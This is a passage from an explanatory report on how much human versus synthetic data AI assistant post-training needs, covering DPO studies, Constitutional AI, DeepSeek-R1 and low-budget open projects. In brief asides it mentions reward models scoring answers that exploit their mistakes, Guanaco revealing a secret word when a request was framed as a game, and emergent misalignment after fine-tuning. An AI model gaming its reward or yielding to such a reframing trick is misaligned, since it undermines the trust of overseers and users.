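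Without any demonstrations, the smaller models hardly improved. The larger ones eventually got better at summarising and following instructions, but made only modest progress in mathematics. With 10,000 examples in total, making a tenth of them demonstrations improved results on tests like GSM8K by 15 to 20 per cent.

Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 answers from each version to find out why. The base model often gave a bare answer with no working, even when told to go step by step. Training on comparisons alone produced some working, but not in the required format and with little gain in accuracy. The researchers suggest that DPO kept the model close to a starting point that rarely showed its working. Lowering $\beta$ helped slightly, while a few demonstrations changed the starting point.

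These results are for demonstrations and comparisons that cost the same. The researchers then tried other prices. Their mathematics data, which GPT-4o produced, cost about 0.23 cents per demonstration and 0.11 cents per comparison, a ratio of 2:1. For human work, they cite $0.50 to $1.00 per written example and $0.67 per comparison. They estimate that ratio at between 2:1 and 1:1, although the prices they cite give between 1.5:1 and 0.75:1. They also simulated ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. Spending mainly on demonstrations made sense only with a small budget or if demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons.

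A dollar pays for a few minutes of a crowdworker's time, which is too little for a carefully researched answer. At $50, a demonstration would cost about 75 times as much as a $0.67 comparison, far outside the simulated range. But judging two long expert answers would also cost much more than $0.67, so the advantage of comparisons would be smaller than this ratio suggests.

### Human and synthetic comparisons for the same money

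In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) asked whether a fixed budget is better spent on human or synthetic comparisons. They trained Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B for helpfulness or for summarisation. They first used supervised fine-tuning to train each model on the winning responses, then ran DPO on the same comparisons. Nobody wrote demonstrations for the experiment, so it doesn't test whether a model's answers can replace good human-written ones.

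The human comparisons came from existing datasets. For the synthetic comparisons, an 8-billion-parameter assistant from the Tülu 3 project simulated users with randomly chosen personas and wrote two candidate responses to each final request. Another model, Qwen-3-32B, judged each pair 32 times, and the majority vote determined the winner.

| Source of comparisons | Price each | Number for $200 | Number for $1,000 |
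|---|---|---|---|
| Human | $1.30 | 153 | 769 |
| Synthetic, helpfulness | $0.0102 | about 19,600 | about 98,000 |
| Synthetic, summarisation | $0.0194 | about 10,300 | about 51,500 |

Judging accounted for nearly all of the cost of the synthetic data. For the whole helpfulness set, writing the conversations cost $16 and judging them cost $1,053. On average, 91.9 per cent of the 32 votes agreed with the majority, so a single vote would have given mostly the same labels at about a twentieth of the total cost.

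The price of human annotation is a rough estimate. Banerjee and colleagues divided the $60,000 or more that Anthropic had paid crowdworkers for an earlier project by the number of samples. But those workers had been trying to provoke harmful replies and rating their own success, not comparing pairs of responses. The conclusions held at every price the researchers tried, from $1.00 to $1.60 per sample.

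They tested both kinds of data at budgets from $100 to $1,000, and also tested human data at $13,000. For each task, the language model gpt-oss-20b compared the trained model's responses to 2,048 test prompts with reference responses that people had preferred.

On helpfulness, a few hundred dollars of synthetic data produced most of the improvement, and spending more added little. Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6 to 79.4 per cent at $1,000, while the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5 to 17.5 per cent. Spending up to $1,000 on HelpSteer3, the best of the human datasets, left the models' scores close to where they were before training. At $13,000, human data beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo.

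The researchers describe the $13,000 budget at which human data caught up as roughly two orders of magnitude larger, but it is 33 to 65 times the $200 to $400 at which synthetic data already did well. They also tested no helpfulness budgets between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data may have caught up at a much lower price.

Human data didn't match synthetic data on summarisation at any budget tested. Llama's best win rate was 72 per cent with synthetic data and 59 per cent with human data. Training on 230 human comparisons cut Qwen's win rate from 41 per cent to 20 per cent. Qwen needed about 6,000 comparisons, costing $7,800, to return to its starting rate, and reached 53 per cent with 12,000. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small training set can damage a skill the base model already has before there is enough data to improve it.

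Mixing the two sources didn't help. With a budget of $13,000 and 95 to 99 per cent of it spent on human data, models trained on the mixture nearly always had lower average win rates than models trained on the better source alone. Synthetic comparisons are so much cheaper that even a mixture with 90 per cent of the money spent on human data contains about 14 synthetic comparisons for every human one. The researchers didn't test human data aimed at the synthetic set's weaknesses, which might be a better use of a small human-data budget.

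### How far to trust these win rates

Language models chose the winners both in the synthetic training data and in the final test. They were different models, but if they share biases that people don't have, the synthetic data had an unfair advantage. A bias toward long answers probably doesn't explain the result, since the models trained on synthetic data wrote shorter answers.

Two of the researchers checked the test judge by labelling 50 comparisons for each task. They agreed with each other on 80 per cent of the helpfulness comparisons but only 60 per cent of the summary comparisons, where guessing would give about 50 per cent. The judge agreed with them roughly as often as they agreed with each other. The summarisation result therefore depends on differences in quality that the two researchers often disagreed about.

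The choice of human dataset also mattered a lot. Models trained on Stanford Human Preferences, which infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, scored lower than they had before that training in all three model families. Filtering by subject and score didn't fix this. A comment can score well because it is funny or because many people saw it, and it may not read like an assistant's answer. LIMA did well with highly rated Stack Exchange answers, so free human judgements can be useful, but developers have to check them first.

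All the models were small, including the one that generated the synthetic data. A stronger generator might raise the level at which synthetic data stops helping, and a larger base model might benefit more from human data.

### Tasks where people still add something

In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic data for classification tasks, such as identifying the topic of a sentence, in 11 languages. They gave Llama 3 70B ten human-labelled examples and had it generate more. They then trained smaller models on equal numbers of human and synthetic examples, repeating each experiment 20 times.

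Human and synthetic data worked about equally well in fine-tuning with up to about 100 examples. With 400, human data did better by up to 10 percentage points in languages with little or moderate training text, such as Welsh and Swahili, and by up to 5 points in English and German. Training on human data also failed less often. Pecher and colleagues attribute the difference to the synthetic examples being less varied and less informative.

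This comparison used equal numbers of examples, not equal cost. A developer could buy far more than 400 synthetic examples for the price of 400 human ones, but scores had already begun to stagnate, so more examples of the same kind might not have closed the gap, though asking the generator for more varied ones might have. The tasks also only required choosing a label, which is very different from writing a good answer.

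Human-written answers had less of an advantage in programming. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere on human or synthetic solutions to the same problems. The resulting models scored within one percentage point of each other.

People were harder to replace at checking the solutions. A common method is to have a model write both a program and the tests it must pass. Gureja and colleagues had programmers review the simplest kind of model-written tests for 300 solutions, and only 21 per cent were both correct and complete. Of the solutions that failed the model's tests, 49 per cent passed tests written by junior programmers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the model's tests and the experts' tests was 0.07, compared with 0.77 between tests by junior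 and senior programmers.

A developer who trusts such tests may therefore throw away many good solutions. Requiring solutions to pass more than two tests made the trained model worse, apparently because it removed the harder problems. Dropping the tests altogether would also be a mistake, because training on solutions that had passed their tests gave scores 3 points higher than training on solutions to the same problems that had failed.

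### Constitutional AI and AI feedback

Anthropic used a model's judgements instead of people's for one part of an assistant's training, teaching it to avoid harm. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with an assistant trained on human comparisons for helpfulness only. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. The researchers had the assistant criticise its own answer against a written principle and rewrite it, repeating this four times with randomly chosen principles. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, and on ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

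In the next stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and another model gave AI feedback by choosing the less harmful one according to a principle. The researchers recorded the probability the judging model assigned to each choice, which worked much better than recording only its preferred answer. They combined 182,831 of these AI comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on them and continued as in RLHF. At the prices in *Human or Synthetic?*, 182,831 comparisons would cost about $238,000 from people and $1,900 from models.

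Crowdworkers judged the new assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained with human labels for harm. It also explained its refusals, whereas the older one often gave evasive answers. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because these crowdworkers were told to prefer explanations to evasion, while the workers who supplied the older labels were not and had rewarded evasive answers.

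The same mismatch also shows an advantage of the method. A developer that changes its mind about what a good refusal looks like can rewrite a principle and have a model relabel the data, instead of paying people to judge everything again. But a model can still learn the principles badly. With too much training, the assistant became harsh or added stock reassurances, such as telling users they were valued.

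Constitutional AI replaced the human labels for harm but still relied on other human data. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and a model wrote 140,335 more in the same style. People also wrote the 16 principles for each stage, the worked examples that showed the models what to do, and the helpfulness comparisons needed to train the assistant that wrote the criticisms. Bai and colleagues collected more than 18,000 further human comparisons to test whether the method worked.

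### R1-Zero: training without demonstrations

For some tasks, a program can check the model's output, for example by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running code on test cases. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek used such checks to train R1-Zero from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, by reinforcement learning, without first training it on demonstrations. The researchers suspected that human examples of reasoning might limit what the model could discover.

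A short template told the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer. For each question, the model generated 16 responses. Each response $i$ earned a reward $r_i$ for a correct answer and for the right format, with no reward model involved. The training algorithm then calculated

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

and made responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose that all 16 responses have the right format and 4 are correct. Each correct response then gets 1.73 and each wrong one $-0.58$. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore depends on a base model that can already solve some of the problems some of the time.

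The model generated about 5.3 million responses over 10,400 training steps, with 512 responses per step. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition problems rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, or to 86.7 per cent using the most common of several answers to each problem. Its responses also became longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point, its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased.

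R1-Zero worked much less well as an assistant. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English, since V3-Base had trained mostly on those two languages and the reward didn't depend on which one the model used. It was also weak at writing and general questions, which the training hadn't covered.

### R1: adding a few thousand demonstrations

To fix these problems, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on thousands of long worked solutions in a more conversational style. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), some were R1-Zero outputs that human annotators had corrected. DeepSeek hasn't disclosed the set's exact composition.

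DeepSeek then ran more reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. It used the resulting model to generate solutions and kept the correct ones. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that the next fine-tuning set contained 600,000 of these reasoning examples and about 200,000 other examples, such as writing tasks, that DeepSeek took from V3's fine-tuning data or generated with V3. A final round of reinforcement learning used automatic checks and reward models.

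The table shows percentage scores at each stage. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a language model judges answers to general prompts. Dev1 to Dev3 are DeepSeek's names for the intermediate models.

| Model | Latest training | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 46.6 | 24.7 | 77.9 | 75.8 |
| R1-Dev1 | Thousands of demonstrations | 71.7 | 50.1 | 59.0 | 66.1 |
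| R1-Dev2 | Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 72.0 | 55.8 | 74.0 | 70.7 |
| R1-Dev3 | About 800,000 demonstrations | 78.1 | 62.1 | 78.1 | 71.2 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning with reward models added | 83.3 | 87.6 | 79.8 | 71.5 |

A few thousand demonstrations made the model much better at following instructions. Dev1's IFEval score was 25 points higher than R1-Zero's, and its AlpacaEval score was twice as high. Its AIME score was 19 points lower, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of demonstrations, but Dev1 also hadn't been through R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. Dev1 still scored 59.0 per cent on AIME, compared with 15.6 per cent at the start of R1-Zero's training. That is a large gain for a few thousand examples, and it resembles the results of s1 and LIMO. Some of Dev1's examples used methods that R1-Zero had found through millions of attempts.

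Reinforcement learning then recovered most of the difference on AIME, but it didn't do so on every test. R1 scored 4 points lower than R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond's science questions and 9 points lower on a set of Chinese olympiad problems.

DeepSeek concludes that reasoning depends more on hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computation than on large-scale human annotation. This holds only where answers can be checked reliably. DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 comparisons judged by V3, but such a model can give high scores to answers that exploit its mistakes. The company therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps. For tasks without a reliable automatic signal, it used human annotation to create demonstrations.

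### Who paid for the human data?

R1-Zero's post-training used no demonstrations, but its base model's pretraining data contained many. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, that data included a substantial amount of mathematics and code, much of it with worked reasoning. Some web pages in the data also contained answers from OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it didn't add these on purpose. Those answers may reflect human demonstrations and comparisons that OpenAI had paid for.

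Synthetic data raises the same problem more directly. Its price covers running the model that wrote it, but not the human work that made the model good enough to write it. The total human work behind a dataset can be written as

$$H = h_{\text{new}} + \sum_k w_k H_k,$$

where $h_{\text{new}}$ is the work that people do specifically for the dataset, $H_k$ is the human work behind each model $k$ used to make it, and $w_k$ is the share of that work charged to this dataset.

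Setting every $w_k$ to zero leaves out earlier human work. By that count, the comparisons in *Human or Synthetic?* needed almost no human labour beyond designing and running the process. The alternative is to include the earlier work. The assistant that wrote the conversations had trained on the Tülu 3 set, which contains over 100,000 human demonstrations. Suppose, for illustration, that these were worth $1.30 each, or $130,000 in total. Charging all of that to the 105,128 helpfulness comparisons would add $1.24 to the price of each, making them almost as expensive as human comparisons. If a hundred projects of the same size shared the cost, it would add only 1.2 cents per comparison.

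Even the larger figure leaves out the human data used to train the judge, Qwen-3-32B, and the models that wrote the synthetic part of Tülu 3. Their developers haven't published enough to work out how much they used.

Counting only new work is right for a developer who can download a good assistant and wants to know what the next dataset will cost. It would mislead someone asking whether assistants can be built without human data, or someone planning an assistant for a language that existing models write badly. Including the earlier work behind the reused model is better for both purposes, but adding such totals across projects would count the same demonstrations again each time somebody reused the model.

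## Alignment-style training outside the large laboratories

A university group or public body that wants to train its own assistant needs a strong base model, prompts that resemble what its users will ask, people to write or judge answers, computing power, and a way to evaluate the result. Most of these groups cannot afford to pretrain a strong base model, but they can download one for free. The computing power for fine-tuning has also become very cheap, unless the project includes a lot of reinforcement learning.

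The other needs depend more on people. Anyone can invent prompts, but realistic ones are hard to get without users. Writing careful answers takes hours. Evaluation is easy to underestimate. A team can run standard benchmarks in an afternoon, but finding out whether people like the answers and can trust them takes a lot of human judgement. PALMS needed 108 ratings for every training example.

### Chatbots on small budgets in 2023

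In the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, several groups trained assistants on example answers from different sources. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford had an OpenAI model write the answers for *Alpaca*. The software company Databricks asked its employees to write them for Dolly 2.0 (Willison, 2023). *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset that volunteers wrote and ranked on a website. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) then used part of that dataset to train Guanaco, the model described in *QLoRA*, on a single graphics processor (GPU).

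| Model | People | Examples | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | Five students as judges | 52,000, written by a model | Under $500 for data, under $100 for training | 90 wins and 89 losses against OpenAI's text-davinci-003 |
| Dolly 2.0 12B | About 5,000 employees | 15,000, written by people | Staff time | Lacked some skills of the first Dolly |
| OpenAssistant 30B | Over 13,500 volunteers | 161,443 messages, 95% written by people | Volunteers' time and donated computation | Chat rating of 1,068 after RLHF, against ChatGPT's 1,110 |
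| Guanaco 65B | No new writers | About 9,000, from OpenAssistant | 24 hours on one GPU | 99.3% of ChatGPT's score, with GPT-4 as judge |

Alpaca's near tie is weak evidence. The judges didn't know which model had written which answer, but they were all developers of Alpaca, and they tested only single requests. Taori and colleagues also noticed that Alpaca seemed to hallucinate more than the OpenAI model. For example, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. Alpaca cost less than $600 to make, but they later closed its public demonstration because of hosting costs and inadequate content filters.

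OpenAI's terms of use prohibited using its model to develop competitors, which was one reason the Stanford team limited Alpaca to academic research. Databricks wanted an assistant that businesses could use, so for Dolly 2.0 it replaced model-written answers with 15,000 written by its employees. If each answer took half an hour, at $50 an hour, the writing cost $375,000. That is more than 12,000 times the cost of training the first Dolly, which Databricks put at under $30.

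Dolly 2.0, trained on expensive answers written by Databricks employees, lacked some of the first Dolly's abilities, such as writing well-formatted letters, according to the documentation on the hosting site OpenI. The two versions started from different base models, so the answers may not have caused the difference. Azure AI's catalogue entry for the model, *databricks dolly v2 12b*, warns that the employees' answers may contain typos and factual errors. In Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), chief executive Ali Ghodsi points out that the writers were mostly men at a technology company, with very few doctors or musicians among them.

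OpenAssistant's volunteers came from a wider range of countries and wrote in 35 languages, but English and Spanish dominated. In a survey of contributors, 89 per cent described themselves as male, and the median age was 26. A few very active volunteers wrote a large share of the data. To keep volunteers interested, the website awarded points and published leaderboards, including a "Trollboard" that helped moderators find misbehaving users.

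The volunteers supplied far more opening prompts than the project could use. Of 66,497 conversations, 52,159 contained only a first prompt that no one had yet continued, and 10,968 were complete. This suggests that volunteers provide prompts much more readily than finished conversations, though prompts from AI enthusiasts may not represent what other people would ask.

RLHF didn't help OpenAssistant as reliably as it had helped InstructGPT. It raised the 30-billion-parameter model's chat rating from 979 to 1,068, but the model's score on a programming test fell from 0.20 to 0.15, compared with 0.72 for ChatGPT. Kilcher and colleagues suspect this is because their volunteers ranked messages written by other volunteers, whereas OpenAI's contractors ranked outputs from the model that OpenAI was training. If they are right, developers outside the large laboratories can't expect the same benefit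 from reusing rankings of human answers.

### Fine-tuning on one graphics processor

Fully fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model takes more than 780 gigabytes of memory, or about 12 bytes per parameter. The parameters take up only a small part of this, and the rest holds the information that the training algorithm needs to update them. Dettmers and colleagues reduced the total to less than 48 gigabytes, which fits on one professional GPU.

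They froze the base model and stored each parameter in about 4 bits instead of 16, which takes roughly 33 gigabytes for 65 billion parameters. They then added small trainable matrices, called low-rank adapters, to its layers. If a layer normally multiplies its input $X$ by a matrix $W$, its output becomes

$$Y = XW + s\,XL_1L_2,$$

where $s$ is a constant and training changes only $L_1$ and $L_2$. Suppose that $W$ has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or 67 million numbers. If $L_1$ is 64 columns wide and $L_2$ is 64 rows high, they contain about 1 million numbers between them. The training algorithm therefore has to keep track of less than 2 per cent as many values.

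This method matched ordinary fine-tuning in tests on models small enough to train both ways. It also let Dettmers and colleagues train more than 1,000 models, which few academic groups could have done before.

Guanaco's 99.3 per cent of ChatGPT's score is an uncertain result, because the test had only 80 prompts and a margin of error of 4.4 points either way. GPT-4, which did the scoring, also tended to score the first answer higher, so Guanaco got 101.9 per cent of ChatGPT's score in one order and 96.7 in the other. Dettmers and colleagues warn that the chatbot benchmarks of the time were not trustworthy. They found that Guanaco was weak at mathematics and sounded confident when it was wrong about obscure facts. It refused a direct request for a secret word but revealed it when the user called the request a game.

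A 65-billion-parameter model trained on 450,000 examples from FLAN v2, a collection of older language tasks, got only 48.4 per cent of ChatGPT's score on a chat benchmark. Guanaco, trained on about 9,000 examples from volunteers, scored higher. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the FLAN model answered 63.9 per cent of questions correctly and Guanaco 62.2, while the base model scored 63.4 without fine-tuning. The volunteers' examples were therefore enough to make the model pleasant to talk to, but they added nothing measurable to its knowledge. LIMA and *LIMIT* found much the same with a thousand examples.

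These four models are now mainly of historical interest. Low-rank adapters remain a standard tool, and researchers still use the OpenAssistant answers, as Becker and colleagues did in their 2026 experiments on unfamiliar facts. To train new assistants, most open projects now use public datasets and answers from open-weight models, which produce better-written answers than the OpenAI model behind Alpaca and come with fewer restrictions. Matching the ChatGPT of 2023 is also no longer a demanding test.

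### A non-profit that runs the whole process

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, has gone much further than the 2023 projects. For Tülu 3, it did all the post-training itself, starting from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. Meta had also turned these base models into assistants, so the results allow a direct comparison of the two organizations' post-training.

Lambert and colleagues chose the skills they wanted to improve, built a set of tests for them, and removed training examples that overlapped with the tests. They also kept a second set of tests that they didn't look at during development, to check whether they had tuned the training too closely to the first.

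On the development tests, Tülu 3 70B averaged 76.2, against 74.1 for Meta's assistant and 75.3 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. It scored 88.3 on safety, against 76.5 for Meta's assistant, but Meta's was better at following instructions with checkable constraints, at 88.0 to 83.2. Ai2 had an advantage because it chose these tests and developed its recipe with them, while Meta presumably had other aims. Even so, Ai2, a non-profit, started from the same Meta base model and did about as well as Meta without paying for any new human comparisons.

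Ai2's *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on the largest Tülu 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. Training used 256 GPUs, and each round took about 35 minutes. The team intended to train for longer but ran out of computing resources while the model was still improving at mathematics.

Ai2 did both the pretraining and the post-training for Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. Pretraining, including its final stages, took 47 days, and post-training took 9, or 16 per cent of the total. The corresponding share for InstructGPT was less than 2 per cent, although OpenAI's figure counts only the main training runs.

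The team spent much of the post-training time finding settings that worked. For supervised fine-tuning, they tried four learning rates (how far each training step moves the parameters) at once, running each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. That took 36,864 GPU-hours, or about $74,000 at the same price. They write that post-training theory is less developed than pretraining theory, so they have to run several experiments for each new base model.

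A further 21 days of reinforcement learning produced Olmo 3.1 Think, which came close to Alibaba's Qwen3 32B in mathematics, scoring 80.6 on the 2024 AIME problems against Qwen3's 80.8. It scored well below Qwen3 on GPQA's science questions, with 57.5 against 67.3. Olmo's pretraining used about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen3's.

The $2.75 million excludes salaries and the earlier research on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, where the team developed its methods. The paper names more than 60 people, about 30 of them as core contributors. If 30 people each cost $200,000 a year, a year of their work would cost $6 million, more than twice the price of the computation. A university group could rent the GPUs for post-training but would have trouble hiring that many experienced people.

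### Public bodies and language communities

Unlike Ai2, governments and language communities often want a model that works in their own languages, or one that a foreign company can't take away. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the resources behind several such models.

A public consortium trained Switzerland's Apertus 70B on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Training used about 15 trillion tokens and 6 million GPU-hours, or $12 million at $2 an hour. On Ettinger and colleagues' tests, the assistant version scored 70.4 for following instructions and 36.2 for mathematics, while Ai2's previous 32-billion-parameter assistant, OLMo 2, scored 85.8 and 49.2. The Apertus base model was also weaker at mathematics, so post-training doesn't fully explain the gap. The tests come from a rival project and are mainly in English, so they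 don't show how well Apertus does in the languages its makers care about.

SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, was cheaper to build because it started from existing open-weight models. Its developers continued the pretraining of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 200 billion tokens, then fine-tuned it on 12.3 million instruction-answer pairs in English and 4.5 million in Southeast Asian languages. The total was about 76,000 GPU-hours, or $152,000 at $2 an hour.

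If each of the 4.5 million pairs had taken an hour of work and cost $50, the total would have been $225 million, so most of them must have come from models, translation or older datasets. The continued pretraining is more relevant to how much human data these projects need. If a base model knows a language badly, a thousand good answers in that language probably can't make up for it. LIMO's explanation of its own success would also suggest this. SEA-LION's developers didn't test the idea, but they used most of their computation for continued pretraining, where 200 billion tokens take about 58,000 GPU-hours at typical speeds.

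For some languages, no company sells the data. The introduction to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, which has almost no commercial market. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. These models recognise or produce speech and are not assistants, but anyone training a Māori assistant would also need to find fluent speakers who trust the project.

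### A budget for a thousand answers

Suppose that a small organisation wants to turn an open-weight base model with 32 billion parameters into an assistant, using 1,000 new human demonstrations. The examples have 750,000 tokens in total, as LIMA's did, and the model makes ten passes through them. The usual approximation gives

$$C \approx 6 \times (32 \times 10^9) \times (7.5 \times 10^6) \approx 1.4 \times 10^{18} \text{ operations}.$$

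An H100 that performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second would need one hour to train a 32-billion-parameter model on 7.5 million tokens. Ettinger and colleagues measured 1,960 tokens per second on each GPU when training their model of that size, which gives 64 minutes. Either way, the training costs about $2.

One GPU doesn't have enough memory for full fine-tuning, which would take 384 gigabytes at 12 bytes per parameter. An H100 has 80. The organisation would probably rent a server with eight GPUs and finish each run in well under an hour, or use low-rank adapters on a single GPU. Fine-tuning s1, a model of the same size, took about seven GPU-hours.

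The table adds the other costs, with assumptions about prices that a reader can replace.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Free download | $0 |
| Answers | 1,000, at one hour and $50 each | $50,000 |
| Computation | Eight H100s for two days, at $2 an hour each | $768 |
| Evaluation | Four comparisons of two models, each with 300 prompts, three judges and five minutes per judgement, at $50 an hour | $15,000 |
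| Engineer | Six months, at $150,000 a year | $75,000 |
| Total | | $140,768 |

Computation accounts for about 0.5 per cent of the total cost, even including two days of trial runs. Using synthetic answers, at about a cent each, would cut the total by a little over a third, and nearly all the remaining money would still pay for people.

Pretraining a model like Olmo 3 32B on 5.5 trillion tokens takes about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ operations, 730,000 times as many as one fine-tuning run. But the 47 days of pretraining cost about $2.3 million at $2 per GPU-hour, only 46 times the price of the 1,000 answers.

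This budget buys an assistant roughly like LIMA on a better base model. It leaves out safety testing, a second round of examples to address failures that users find, and reinforcement learning, which can cost more than everything else in the table. Ai2's additional 21 days of reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 used 224 GPUs, which would cost about $226,000 at the same GPU price. The reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1, a much larger Chinese model, cost $530,000 according to *Buy versus Build an LLM*. Many outsiders avoid this expense by training on solutions from a model that has already been through reinforcement learning, as the s1 team did, but they then depend on whoever paid for that model's training.

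### Access to weights, teachers and users

Outsiders can fine-tune only the models that other organisations release. Weights they have already downloaded remain usable, but the next generation may never be released, or may have a more restrictive licence. According to Mozilla, the United States government debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it. Ai2 and the Swiss consortium have reduced this dependence by pretraining their own models, at a cost few others could afford.

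Some developers also release only the finished assistant. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen3 32B has no public base model. A group can still fine-tune such an assistant for its own needs, but can't use it to measure how much human data it takes to turn a base model into an assistant. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none provided all the information about training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

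Open-weight models have stayed fairly close to the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the lag was 93 days, or 177 days for the best American open-weight model. Mozilla cites an average gap of about four months from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The lag also varies by skill, and Barry reports a longer one for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

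These figures make a small organisation's position look better than it is, because the best open-weight models are very large. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the weights of Kimi K3, one of the leading Chinese models, take up 1.56 terabytes, and that Mozilla lists at least 64 processors in its setup for running it. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leading closed model, and the best that fits on one GPU scored 23 points below it. An outsider with one server is therefore working with a model more than four months behind. Raschka points out that laboratories may also have stronger models that they haven't released.

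Terms of use are a smaller obstacle than they were for Alpaca. Developers can now choose an open-weight teacher whose licence allows distillation, and run it without sending any data to another company. The student model will still inherit the teacher's mistakes and habits, some of which the teacher may have learned from a closed model.

The lack of user traffic is harder to fix. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on requests from its customers, but an outsider without customers can't do this. Lambert and colleagues took some of their prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations people had with ChatGPT through a free service. A school or hospital can also collect questions from its own staff, and for a narrow purpose a few hundred of these may be more useful than a million from strangers. But a public collection becomes outdated, and only a company with many users sees new kinds of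 requests, and new ways of misusing the model, as they appear.

### Whether the findings apply to frontier models

Most experiments on small training sets used open-weight models, while the assistants with the most users and the greatest ability to do harm are mostly closed. Outsiders can sometimes pay to fine-tune a closed model, which is how Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. But this fine-tuning starts from the finished assistant, so nobody outside the company can test how many examples would turn the base model into an assistant.

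The general methods seem to carry over from small models to large ones. Dettmers and colleagues chose most of their training settings on a 7-billion-parameter model and kept them up to 65 billion, changing only the learning rate and the number of examples per training step. Ettinger and colleagues also applied a recipe from small models to their 32-billion-parameter model. Conclusions about data carry over less reliably. Smaller Tülu 3 models did better when reinforcement learning used a mixture of tasks, but the 405-billion-parameter version did better when it used only mathematics problems. Since the best choice of data can differ between sizes of the same model family, it could also differ between an open model and another company's frontier model.

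Open-weight results on tone and format probably overstate how much data a frontier model would need, since larger models made better use of small training sets in both PALMS and *LIMIT*. Small open models may understate unwanted side effects, because emergent misalignment was much stronger in OpenAI's more capable models. There is hardly any evidence from open models about an agent's conduct over hundreds of steps.

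Models with similar average benchmark scores can still differ in safety. Tülu 3 70B and Meta's assistant came from the same base model and had averages only 2 points apart, but their safety scores differed by 12 points. An open-weight model could therefore match the overall score of a frontier model from three months earlier and still behave quite differently when a user asks for something dangerous.
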